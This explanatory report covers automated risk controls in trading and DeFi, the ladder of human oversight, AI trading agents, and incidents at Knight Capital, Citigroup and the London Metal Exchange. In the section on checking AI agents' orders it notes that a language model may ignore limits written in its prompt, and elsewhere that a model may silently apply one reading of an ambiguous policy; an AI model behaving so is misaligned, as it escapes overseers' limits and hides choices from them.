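# Human oversight and automatic action in financial risk control systems

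## What automated risk controls watch and what they can do

A financial risk control system is software that compares orders, positions, prices or exposures with limits or forecasts and responds when they look dangerous. Trading firms run these systems on their own orders, brokers on their customers' orders, and exchanges on every order they receive. Blockchain lending programs also contain them, and researchers have started to build them for the authorities that monitor risk across the whole financial system.

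An automated risk control can respond with an alert or an intervention. An alert is a message prompting a person to look or decide, and it changes nothing in the market by itself. In an intervention, the software changes what people can trade or hold by blocking an order, halting trading, selling off a position or cutting a limit. The human supervisor is the person at a firm, exchange or authority who receives the alerts and has the power to act on them.

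Anyone who builds or judges an automated risk control system has to decide whether the software or the supervisor acts, what happens when the system's data or estimates may be unreliable, and how to count its mistakes. Mistakes are hard to count because a blocked order never trades, so no one can observe whether it would have done harm.

### The path of an order

Until the early 2000s, people made most of these checks. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Chicago Fed, 2012) describes how customers phoned in orders, which clerks wrote down and passed on. At each step, someone who knew the state of the market could notice an error. Software now checks an order in less time than a person needs to read it.

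Suppose a trader wants to buy 100 futures contracts (agreements to buy something later at a price fixed now) and types 1,000 by mistake. The trader's own firm checks the order first. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes the usual checks. A maximum order size, or "fat-finger" limit, caps the number of contracts in an order for each instrument. A price tolerance limits how far the order's price can be from a reference such as the current market price. A maximum intraday position caps the total of the new order, the firm's existing holdings and its orders still waiting in the market, because all of those orders might fill. If the firm holds 400 contracts, has orders out for another 300 and sets a cap of 1,500, the order for 1,000 would bring the total to 1,700, so the software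 rejects it. The intended order for 100 would have brought the total to 800 and been accepted.

Firms that trade by algorithm also count messages (new orders, changes and cancellations), because a faulty program can send them far faster than anyone can read them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires these firms to cap messages, order size and order value, and to block orders outside set price bounds. A firm can send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers check it and a designated person authorises that one trade. The control is a hard block because the trader alone cannot override it.

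The order then goes to a broker, who is financially responsible for the customer's trades and so cares about credit as well as size. The US market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer over a credit or capital threshold, or whose price or size suggests an error. Some trading firms connect directly to the exchange with their own software. Their brokers can set limits on a server close to the exchange's machines or use a tool the exchange provides. In 2012, Chicago Fed researchers found that some brokers did neither and relied on the exchange's own checks, which do not stop every erroneous order.

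The exchange checks the order again before adding it to the order book, the list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, requires every trading venue to have a price collar, a maximum order value and a maximum order volume. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls* lists the same limits for the Vienna exchange. These limits have to suit everyone who trades the product, so they tend to be loose. FIA treats the exchange's size limit as a secondary control against orders too large for the market to absorb, and in a busy market an order for 1,000 contracts might well pass. Exchanges may also reject messages above a certain rate, though FIA wants cancellations exempt because a refused cancellation leaves an unwanted order in the market. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which pause or restrict trading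 when the market price leaves a set band.

After the exchange matches the order with a seller's, the controls measure exposure. The exchange sends the firm and its broker a drop copy, which is a report of the filled trade. The trade goes to a clearing house, which settles it and collects margin, meaning collateral against future losses. The broker then checks how much margin the customer is using, and what collateral it has posted, across the whole portfolio. FIA places credit control after the trade because a customer may use several trading systems and brokers, and nobody can calculate its exposure accurately until the reports are combined. US brokers also apply a credit threshold before the trade, but it is a less precise control.

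The overlap between these controls is intentional. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015) calls it "defense-in-depth", a term borrowed from information security for placing several controls at several points, so that if one misses a problem order, another may stop it. The group, which brings together bank supervisors from ten countries and the EU, worried most about how fast a position can build up during the day, before the end-of-day checks run.

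The layers of control leave gaps. When the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 market participants and technology vendors in 2012, most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to save time. One exchange could spot a runaway algorithm that moved the price but not one that slowly added to a position. At times nobody could see a firm's whole exposure, because the firm used several brokers and its trades settled at several clearing houses. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent a flood of orders to the New York Stock Exchange and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. The Chicago Fed listed controls that might have contained the loss, including a cap on orders per period, an intraday position limit and a kill switch, which cancels open orders and prevents new ones. All of these are now standard advice. But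 in 2024 FIA still said it was hard to get an accurate, timely picture of positions across several trading channels.

### Systems that watch a network

Checks on orders cover one firm at a time. Losses can also spread from one institution to the next, and a system that monitors for this needs data on which institutions would lose money if another failed.

In *DeXposure-Claw*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for decentralised finance (DeFi), in which blockchain programs called protocols do the lending and trading. One protocol is exposed to another when it holds tokens that the other issues or is economically linked to, and the researchers measure that exposure in dollars. Their data contain 283 weekly snapshots of the network, from March 2020 to August 2025, and cover 4,300 protocols.

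A forecasting model estimates what the network will look like in 1, 4, 8 and 12 weeks. Software then computes five statistics on each forecast, such as how concentrated the exposures are, and raises an alert when a statistic is more than two standard deviations from its average, both measured over its recent history. The software also runs five stress scenarios, including the failure of a single protocol and a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually a dollar) losing its peg. A large language model receives the alerts and scenario losses and drafts tickets for a human supervisor. Each ticket names protocols, cites its evidence and carries one of four labels: Monitor, Investigate, Recommend-Reduce or Contingency. If the data look unreliable, the system goes into safe mode, in which it issues only Monitor and Investigate tickets.

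An order check uses an exact number, such as 1,000 contracts, and the only doubt is whether the trader meant to enter it. The DeFi system uses a prediction of the future network, so a ticket can be wrong about the facts as well as about what to do. Its advantage is that it runs once a week, so a person has time to consider its advice before anything happens.

### A ladder of authority

Controls differ in how much they may do without a person. From least authority to most:

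1. Record. The software keeps a log and does nothing else, as with the drop copy of each trade.
2. Alert. A broker's system warns that a customer is approaching a daily loss limit, and broker and customer discuss what to do before the customer reaches it.
3. Recommend. DeXposure-Claw drafts a ticket that advises reducing exposure to certain protocols, and the authority decides whether to follow it.
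4. Hold until a person confirms. Customers of the US brokerage Robinhood can make an AI trading agent get their approval before each trade, as Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A soft block, which stops an order until the trader confirms it, works the same way.
5. Act and let a person reverse it. After a set number of repeated executions the software switches a trading strategy off, and the strategy stays off until an authorised person switches it on again.
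6. Act finally. A DeFi lending protocol sells a borrower's collateral when its value has fallen too far, and nobody can call the sale back.

A single control can take more than one kind of action. A position limit, for example, may warn the trader as the total nears the cap and then reject the order that would breach it. Switching off a strategy is only partly reversible, since a supervisor can switch it back on but cannot recover the trades it missed while it was off. Completed trades on an exchange, however, are not always final, because exchange rulebooks typically allow the exchange to adjust or cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices within a time limit.

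"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve, so it belongs on the rung where the software waits for a person to confirm. "Human on the loop" means that the software acts and a person can stop or reverse it. A June 2026 consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defines human in the loop as human approval of every decision the AI makes. It defines human on the loop more broadly, as "human intervention periodically or only where necessary", which includes a chatbot that calls for a person when a customer gets frustrated. *Four arrangements one name what human in the loop actually means*, by the software vendor Prove AI, reports a finer division from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). That division includes "human support", where AI recommends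 and a person acts, and "human out of the loop", where the AI is fully autonomous. None of these labels indicates whether the person has the time or information to use their power over the system.

### Four outcomes

A control can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. For a limit on order size they look like this:

| | The control intervened | The control did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | Needed and made: the limit stops the mistyped order for 1,000 contracts | Needed and missed: the mistyped order reaches the market |
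| Intervention not needed | Not needed and made: the limit stops a firm that did want 1,000 contracts | Not needed and not made: an ordinary order for 100 goes through |

Stopping the firm that did want 1,000 contracts is a false intervention. Whoever sets the limit has to balance false interventions against missed ones, because a lower limit catches more typing mistakes but also stops more genuine large orders. Alerts have the same four outcomes, except that a false alert takes up somebody's attention instead of blocking a trade.

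Whether an intervention was needed depends on the standard used, and people can reasonably choose different ones. If a mistyped order would have made money, blocking it was needed by the standard of the trader's intention but not by the standard of preventing loss. Shu and colleagues count Recommend-Reduce and Contingency tickets as interventions, although these tickets are only advice. Published "false-intervention rates" also use different denominators, so two systems with the same rate may behave quite differently.

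### Language models that advise and trade

In DeXposure-Claw a language model writes the recommendations, but in some other systems language models place the orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers literature up to the end of September 2026 and identifies 80 studies, mostly from the past few years, of systems that produce actual trades or positions and have been tested on the results. A typical system takes in prices and news, retrieves its earlier decisions from memory, reasons about what to do, sends an order and uses the outcome in the next round.

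Such programs have also reached the general public. At the end of September 2026, Robinhood began offering agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers can tell an agent in plain English to buy $200 of Ford stock, for example, or to run a strategy overnight. The agent trades from a dedicated account, and customers can cap how much it trades at a time and choose whether to require approval before each trade.

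Most checks along the order's path work the same way when an AI agent sends the order. An order for 1,000 contracts fails a 500-contract limit whether a person or an AI agent sent it, and FIA presents its practices as suitable for both AI and older technology. But with an agent, it's possible that nobody looked at the order before the first check. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks for the US brokerages it oversees.

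Asking a person to confirm every trade would also be impractical at this volume. Roberts reported that by late September agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day on Robinhood's platform, and that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. If those accounts produced all the traffic, each customer would have just under 200 confirmations a day on average. The FSB's list of steps for agents handling money includes requiring human approval only above a certain value, so that a person reviews large transactions and small ones go through without approval.

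## Controls that act without asking a person

An order sent without a person's approval still has to pass the automatic controls. Most of these controls compare a number with a limit, and they differ mainly in which number they use and how soon they can act on it.

| Control | Input | Rule | Action | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size and value | Quantity and price of one order | Neither may exceed its cap | Reject the order | Before the order leaves the firm or enters the book |
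| Price collar | Order price and a reference price | The gap may not exceed a set amount | Reject or hold the order | Before the order enters the book |
| Message-rate limit | Messages per second from one participant | The rate may not stay above a cap | Warn, then reject messages | Once the high rate has lasted a set time |
| Position and credit limits | Filled trades, waiting orders, margin | The total may not exceed a cap | Reject new orders or alert the broker | Before the order for positions, mostly after the trade for credit |
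| Kill switch | A person's decision or a breached limit | Stop this trader or algorithm | Cancel open orders and block new ones | At once, after activation |
| Exchange price band and halt | Recent trade prices | No trades outside the band | Block the trade, then pause the market | Seconds |
| Liquidation | Collateral value and debt | Collateral must cover the debt with a margin | Sell collateral to repay debt | When a liquidator acts |

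### Limits on single orders

Firms need to cap the value of an order as well as its size, because 10,000 shares cost $50,000 at $5 each and $5 million at $500. FIA also wants software to block every order in an instrument until someone sets a size limit for it, because otherwise forgetting to set one would leave order size unlimited.

These limits usually fail because someone set them too high. *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), a press release from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes an extreme case. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could have equaled about three months of trading. Merrill disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell 99%. The limit for some other strategies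 was 25 million shares, and Merrill cut it to 50,000 after the investigation began.

According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds. A business unit loses a trade whenever a limit blocks a genuine order, so its managers have a reason to set limits high. FIA recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits where possible, and the same argument applies to limits on order size. FINRA still finds unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025).

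A price collar depends on its reference price. If the reference is $50 and the collar is 5%, the software rejects an offer to buy at $53. That is right if the trader meant to type $50, but wrong if the market has just moved to $53 and the reference hasn't caught up. FIA warns that collars are most likely to be out of date in stressed markets and in thinly traded products such as options, where some exchanges substitute a theoretical price. A collar also tests each order separately, so a faulty program can send thousands of orders at acceptable prices and move the reference price as it does so.

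Message-rate limits protect other traders as well as the sender, because a flood of messages can slow the market for everyone. But the number of messages is a poor measure of risk. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, may have to update prices in many products at once, while a faulty algorithm can build up a large position with few messages. FIA therefore doubts that one message limit could suit every strategy.

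### Limits on totals, and kill switches

A 500-contract limit on order size would stop one order for 2,000 contracts but not twenty orders for 100 each. A cumulative position limit stops both if its total is complete and the software can block orders when the total reaches the cap. Credit limits usually apply later in the process, so the customer may already hold a position its broker would not have allowed.

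A badly designed cap on order value can also stop a trader from closing a position. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, reported on an AI trading agent that used live market prices but no real money. The software capped the value of new orders but exempted orders that closed an options position, because "a gate that can trap the operator in a position is itself a hazard". Some kill switches similarly let through orders that reduce risk.

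Kill switches are less automatic than the other controls. FIA describes them as a last resort that depends on a qualitative decision, so a person usually has to notice the problem and press the button. The delay this causes is their main weakness. A switch can also block too much trading, for example by stopping several customers who share a broker's connection, and it leaves the firm holding everything it has already bought. FIA says a kill switch may be redundant if the firm, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls.

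A related function, cancel-on-disconnect, works automatically. If a firm's connection to the exchange drops, the exchange tries to cancel the orders the firm sent through that connection. FIA wants this to be optional because cancelling can add risk. Suppose a firm has bought in one market and has a sell order waiting in another to offset the purchase. If the exchange cancels the sell order, the firm is left with the full exposure.

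### Price bands and halts

US exchanges apply the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan to individual stocks. Software sets a reference price by averaging the prices of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. Most large stocks above $3 may trade only within 5% of that price, so a reference price of $25 gives a band of $23.75 to $26.25. The limit is 10% for most smaller stocks. The bands for large stocks double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

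When the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, the stock enters a "limit state". If traders fill or cancel all the quotes at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. If not, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. The same rules apply when the highest bid rises to the top of the band.

The band is designed to stop sudden moves, so a steady fall can avoid triggering it. If a stock dropped 1% every minute, the five-minute average would stay within about 4% of the current price, and the stock could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without touching the band. This is partly intentional, since exchanges want prices to reach a new level when there is real news. The plan also covers only regular trading hours, from 9:30 am to 4 pm, which is harder to defend. FIA recommends that futures exchanges keep their price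 bands active whenever the market is open.

Some halts on futures exchanges stop trading for a few seconds after a very fast price move, and others stop it for minutes after a larger move over an hour or a day. An exchange can also switch to an auction, in which traders submit orders but nothing trades until the exchange finds a price that matches buyers with sellers. FIA wants exchanges to interrupt trading sparingly, because a halt prevents trading from establishing the right price, and whether halts help is an empirical question.

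### Liquidation

In decentralised lending, a borrower deposits tokens as collateral and borrows other tokens against them. Morpho, a lending protocol, tests each loan with a number called the health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

Anyone may liquidate a loan when its health factor falls below 1. For a borrower with $10,000 of collateral, $8,000 of debt and a threshold of 86% (the figure in Morpho's own example), the health factor is $10,000 × 0.86 ÷ $8,000, or 1.075. It falls below 1 if the collateral loses about 7% of its value, dropping below about $9,302. When a borrower has several kinds of collateral, the lending protocol Aave multiplies the value of each by its own threshold and adds up the results, according to Cyfrin Updraft's *health factor*.

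Morpho lets an outsider, called a liquidator, repay the debt and take collateral at a discount, so the protocol doesn't sell the collateral itself. Under Aave's *Health Factor*, a liquidator can repay up to half of the debt at once if the health factor is above 0.95 and the collateral and the debt are each worth at least $2,000. Otherwise the liquidator can repay all of it. Under that rule, a liquidator could repay $4,000 of the example loan and, with a 5% bonus, receive $4,200 of collateral. The borrower would then have $4,800 of collateral, $4,000 of debt and a health factor of 1.03.

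"Automatic" liquidation therefore depends on somebody being able to profit from it. Aave advises liquidators to act only when the bonus exceeds the transaction fee. A 5% bonus on a $40 loan is worth $2, so nobody will liquidate the loan if the fee is $3. The loan then stays open, and if the collateral keeps losing value, it may end up worth less than the debt. The other common failure is a wrong price, which can make the protocol treat a sound loan as a bad one.

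### Why the rules are fixed

US and EU law requires firms to have many of these controls, and nearly all of them follow fixed rules. A limit can move, as the LULD band does every few minutes, but the formula that sets it stays the same. Speed is one reason for the fixed rules. Xia and colleagues consider language models generally unsuitable for stops that must work in under a millisecond. They recommend a fast layer of deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, with a language model working separately to explain what happened.

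Traders also need predictable limits. FIA wants exchanges to publish their thresholds so that firms can calculate when a halt will begin. When a fixed rule rejects an order, anyone can check exactly why. But fixed rules are crude. A 500-contract limit stops a genuine order for 501 and lets through a mistaken one for 499, and someone has to revise the limit as the market changes.

Firms write their risk policies in ordinary language, and some prototypes use a language model to turn them into numbers. Xia and colleagues object that this "injects non-determinism" into software that firms expect to be deterministic, because the model might translate the same policy differently another time. They suggest testing the translated rule on a fixed set of cases instead of relying on the model's explanation of it.

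If a firm translates the policy once and stores the result, the rule will stay consistent from then on, but it may be wrong. For example, a policy that forbids trades of more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital could apply to each trade or to the day's total, and "available" might or might not exclude money committed to waiting orders. If the firm starts the day with $10 million and the model limits each trade to 10% of that sum, ten trades of $1 million would all pass and use up the full amount. A compliance officer who noticed the ambiguity would probably ask what the policy meant, but a language model may apply one reading without flagging the others, leaving the firm unaware of the ambiguity.

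### Checking an AI agent's orders

Limits on an AI agent need to be enforced outside the language model, since the model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 22 systems that can place options orders and found that only 10 enforced a pre-trade limit outside the model. Only 4 calculated and enforced a maximum loss before entering a trade.

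The maximum loss matters because an order-size limit can miss most of the risk in options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, so the seller of the put loses money when the stock falls. Wang and Saxena give the example of a trader who sells a put at $100, buys another at $95 for protection and collects $1 a share overall. This trader can lose at most $400. Without the protective put, the trader could lose $9,900, even though the number of contracts sold is the same.

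*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a fuller set of checks for agents that trade in prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a given event happens. Software outside the prompt checks every order against five constraints:

- a cap on the value of each trade
- a cap on the total value of open positions
- a cap on all the contracts tied to one event
- a stop-loss, which closes a position after it has lost a set fraction of its cost
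- a drawdown halt, which blocks new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak.

The drawdown is the fall from the account's peak value, divided by that peak. An account that has fallen from a peak of $10,000 to $8,500 has a drawdown of 15%.

Such checks work only if someone has entered the limits correctly and switched them on. In Zhang's system, a strategy for buying Nvidia stock allowed purchases while the stock's weight in the portfolio was below 12, intended to mean 12%. But the software recorded weights as decimals, so Nvidia's weight would have been only 1 even if the portfolio held nothing else, and the cap could never have stopped a purchase. The agent found the error in its nightly review, and its human operator approved a correction. In another case, four strategies remained in draft status for days with their stop-losses inactive. Every screen showed them as normal,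 and the operator eventually found the fault by hand.

A more ambitious proposal is to have a computer prove that each order complies. Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which would work like this:

1. Compliance officers write a policy in English.
2. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the policy into Lean 4, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.
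3. When an agent proposes an order, other software intercepts it and adds current figures, such as the firm's available capital.
4. Lean's proof checker tests the claim that this order satisfies the policy. The order goes to the market only if the proof succeeds.

Rashie proposes a design and a plan for introducing it but gives no trial results. In the first phase, the system would block nothing, and staff would compare its decisions with those of human reviewers. Rashie expects a check to take about 5 microseconds. That figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access a computer system, and checking a trade against a policy could take longer.

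The proof would establish only that an order satisfies the rule as written in Lean, given the figures supplied. It can't establish that the translation matches what the compliance officers meant, that the capital figure is current or that 10% is a sensible limit. Rashie accepts that the guarantee is only "relative to the formalized problem statement" and calls translation the system's main vulnerability. But Rashie also promises regulators proof that erroneous orders cannot reach the market, which goes too far. If a trader types 1,000 contracts instead of 100 and the larger order is within the limit, the proof succeeds and the mistaken order goes through. A proof checker would also have approved purchases under Zhang's faulty Nvidia cap, because every possible weight is below 12.

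A proof adds little when a control only compares a number with a single limit. It's more useful when many rules interact. For instance, Amazon proved that in Cedar, its language for writing authorization rules, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it, regardless of the order in which the software reads them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital had several of these controls, but none stopped the large volume of orders that nearly ruined the firm, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

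Knight's order router, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Its servers still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg without it.

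In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-order programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check.

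The first signs were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

After the open, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Without the counting step, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but the information never reached SMARS. Knight's price control, which kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the open.

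The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit couldn't stop them because Knight hadn't connected the account to any software that blocked orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it. It sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they broke their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control.

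Knight had no written plan for such an incident, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost over $460 million, more than the $440 million reported at the time. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

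Knight's $460 million loss works out to about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes without an automatic stop. This is an average, since the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could get rid of the shares. The position grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, fast enough to break the $2 million limit in under a second. With a firm-wide cap of $100 million that blocked further orders, Knight would have reached the cap in about 40 seconds and, if losses had stayed in proportion to the position, lost about $7 million.

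Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, also estimate that kill switches with a five-minute trigger, together with human approval for unusual order flow, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. This estimate deserves little weight because it assumes a 15% chance that the failure would still have caused harm, and it uses a 98% probability of software failure that the researchers derived by treating Knight's one actual loss as if it were an average.

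The Knight case is strong evidence for an exposure cap that can block orders without waiting for a person. Such a cap only has to add up positions and compare the total with a set limit, so it would have worked without any information about Power Peg or the missed server. The case provides no evidence that software should diagnose a fault or choose the repair. Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to do both during live trading, and nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that an autonomous system would have done better.

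The case also does not show where to set the cap. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a firm-wide stop would have blocked many customers' genuine orders along with the faulty ones. The SEC also pointed to a much simpler safeguard, having a second technician check that the new code was on all eight servers.

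## Alerts to human supervisors and why people miss or override them

A hard block stops an order as soon as it breaks a limit. An alert works only if the software detects the problem and sends a message, and a person then notices the message, understands it, decides what to do, has the authority to do it and acts in time. If each of those seven steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the alert would work only about 70% of the time.

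### From threshold to action

Sometimes supervisors miss a problem because no alert reaches them. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm gives several examples. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. In one example, from May 2021, the firm's software began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock. Citigroup had a check for duplicate orders, but a software bug had switched it off four months earlier, so the monitoring staff received no alert. The exchange spotted the problem and told Citigroup, whose staff stopped the orders about 18 minutes later. By then the software had generated more than a million orders.

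Even when the check works, somebody has to choose its threshold, which sets the balance between false alarms and misses. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) studied this balance in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, where participants looked for military targets in a drone simulator. The alert must then reach somebody who expects to act on it, which did not happen with the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff left unread.

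People find it harder to notice a warning they see all the time. In November 2020 a Citigroup trader closed a pop-up warning that some orders would go out with price limits attached. Traders often saw that pop-up because of problems with market data. This time the cause was a real fault, a software update that had wrongly attached the limits to the firm's own trades. The trader noticed the problem only when the orders were slow to fill.

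A person can also read an alert correctly and still misunderstand the situation. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank to Citigroup, which meant buying and selling the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million. Citigroup's monitoring system didn't link the two rejections or rank alerts by size, and its staff worked through the alerts one at a time. They saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first 2 million shares to the closing auction, but didn't see the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

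Even someone who understands an alert may doubt it, hesitate, or lack the authority to act. EU rules require a trading firm's software to raise an alert within five seconds, but people can take much longer to respond.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The PRA and the FCA both fined Citigroup for its most serious failure. Their accounts largely match, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the fullest breakdown of the orders.

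On a UK bank holiday, a trader on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or indices, wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. One of the tools for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The system had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the software created 349 sell orders worth $444 billion in total.

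The trader did check the result, but in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. It mixed hard blocks with soft ones. Most of the warnings were soft blocks on individual orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30% of the stock's average daily volume. The most useful one was a soft block on baskets with a total value above $100 million. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because the price was missing it gave no total. It read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." ("Wave notional" is the value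 of the whole basket.)

The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped every order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Another pop-up then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
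|---|---|---|
| The trader created it | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248bn |
| The order system passed on | 291 | $196bn |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| The algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders that could still trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

Figures for how much Citigroup's controls blocked differ because they cover different stages. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion. The FCA's figure of $255 billion adds seven orders that the trading system refused because of missing data or closed markets. Adding the $163 billion suspended later brings the total to $418 billion, or 94% of the $444 billion basket. That leaves $26 billion rather than $24.6 billion. The difference equals the $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold before the cancellation, although the FCA doesn't give that as the reason. The PRA counts 65 hard-block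 warnings, while the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because some orders broke both hard limits.

The $1.4 billion was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The sales could have been far larger, but the algorithm was designed to spread its orders over the rest of the day, which gave people time to find the mistake.

Within six seconds of the start of trading, the software raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed the job at 8:48 to a desk that mostly looked after clients' orders. That desk didn't escalate the alerts or the suspensions that followed. As European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause, although their own monitoring system linked all the orders to one desk and one trader.

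Another team monitored Citigroup's trading for signs of a disorderly market, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The risk screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, instead of a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10:30. At its average rate of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

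An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

Both regulators put most weight on the lack of a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders, whatever the trader clicked. Citigroup added it 11 days after the incident. But $4 billion is 69 times the size of the intended trade, so catching a smaller typing mistake could still depend on somebody reading a warning.

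### The London Metal Exchange, March 2022

People at Citigroup overlooked alerts about orders that should have been stopped. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how staff at the London Metal Exchange (LME) responded to alerts about blocked orders by switching off the control that was blocking them.

The LME had two kinds of price band. The dynamic band limited the gap between one trade and the next. The static band limited how far the price could move over a longer period, and it was so wide that no metal had hit it until nickel did on 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia is a large producer of nickel, and traders who had bet that the price would fall were buying to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further.

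A small operations team in Hong Kong watched the market during London's night. That morning it widened the static band in steps from $2,350 to $6,000. The team worried that some of the very high prices might be mistakes, but it also asked colleagues in London whether suspending the bands would be reasonable. They agreed, because traders needed to trade and the bands couldn't keep up. The London team then suspended and restored the bands several times during the day, and nickel ended up more than 65% higher.

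The LME's senior managers spent the day discussing whether the market was still orderly. A committee considered a price limit and decided against imposing one immediately, and the managers reserved the right to suspend trading. But nobody told the Hong Kong team about these concerns or asked it to phone if the price kept rising. In the handover email, London explained that it had suspended the bands and that this might happen again.

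When trading resumed at 1:00 a.m. on 8 March, the nickel price kept rising. The Hong Kong team emailed at 1:22, 2:54 and 4:42 to report rises of 4%, 12% and 25%, but nobody monitored those mailboxes overnight. Meanwhile, the team was getting constant alerts that the price bands had rejected orders, and traders were calling and writing to complain. At 4:49, with nickel at about $60,000 a tonne, the team suspended the bands. It told its managers by email 15 minutes later.

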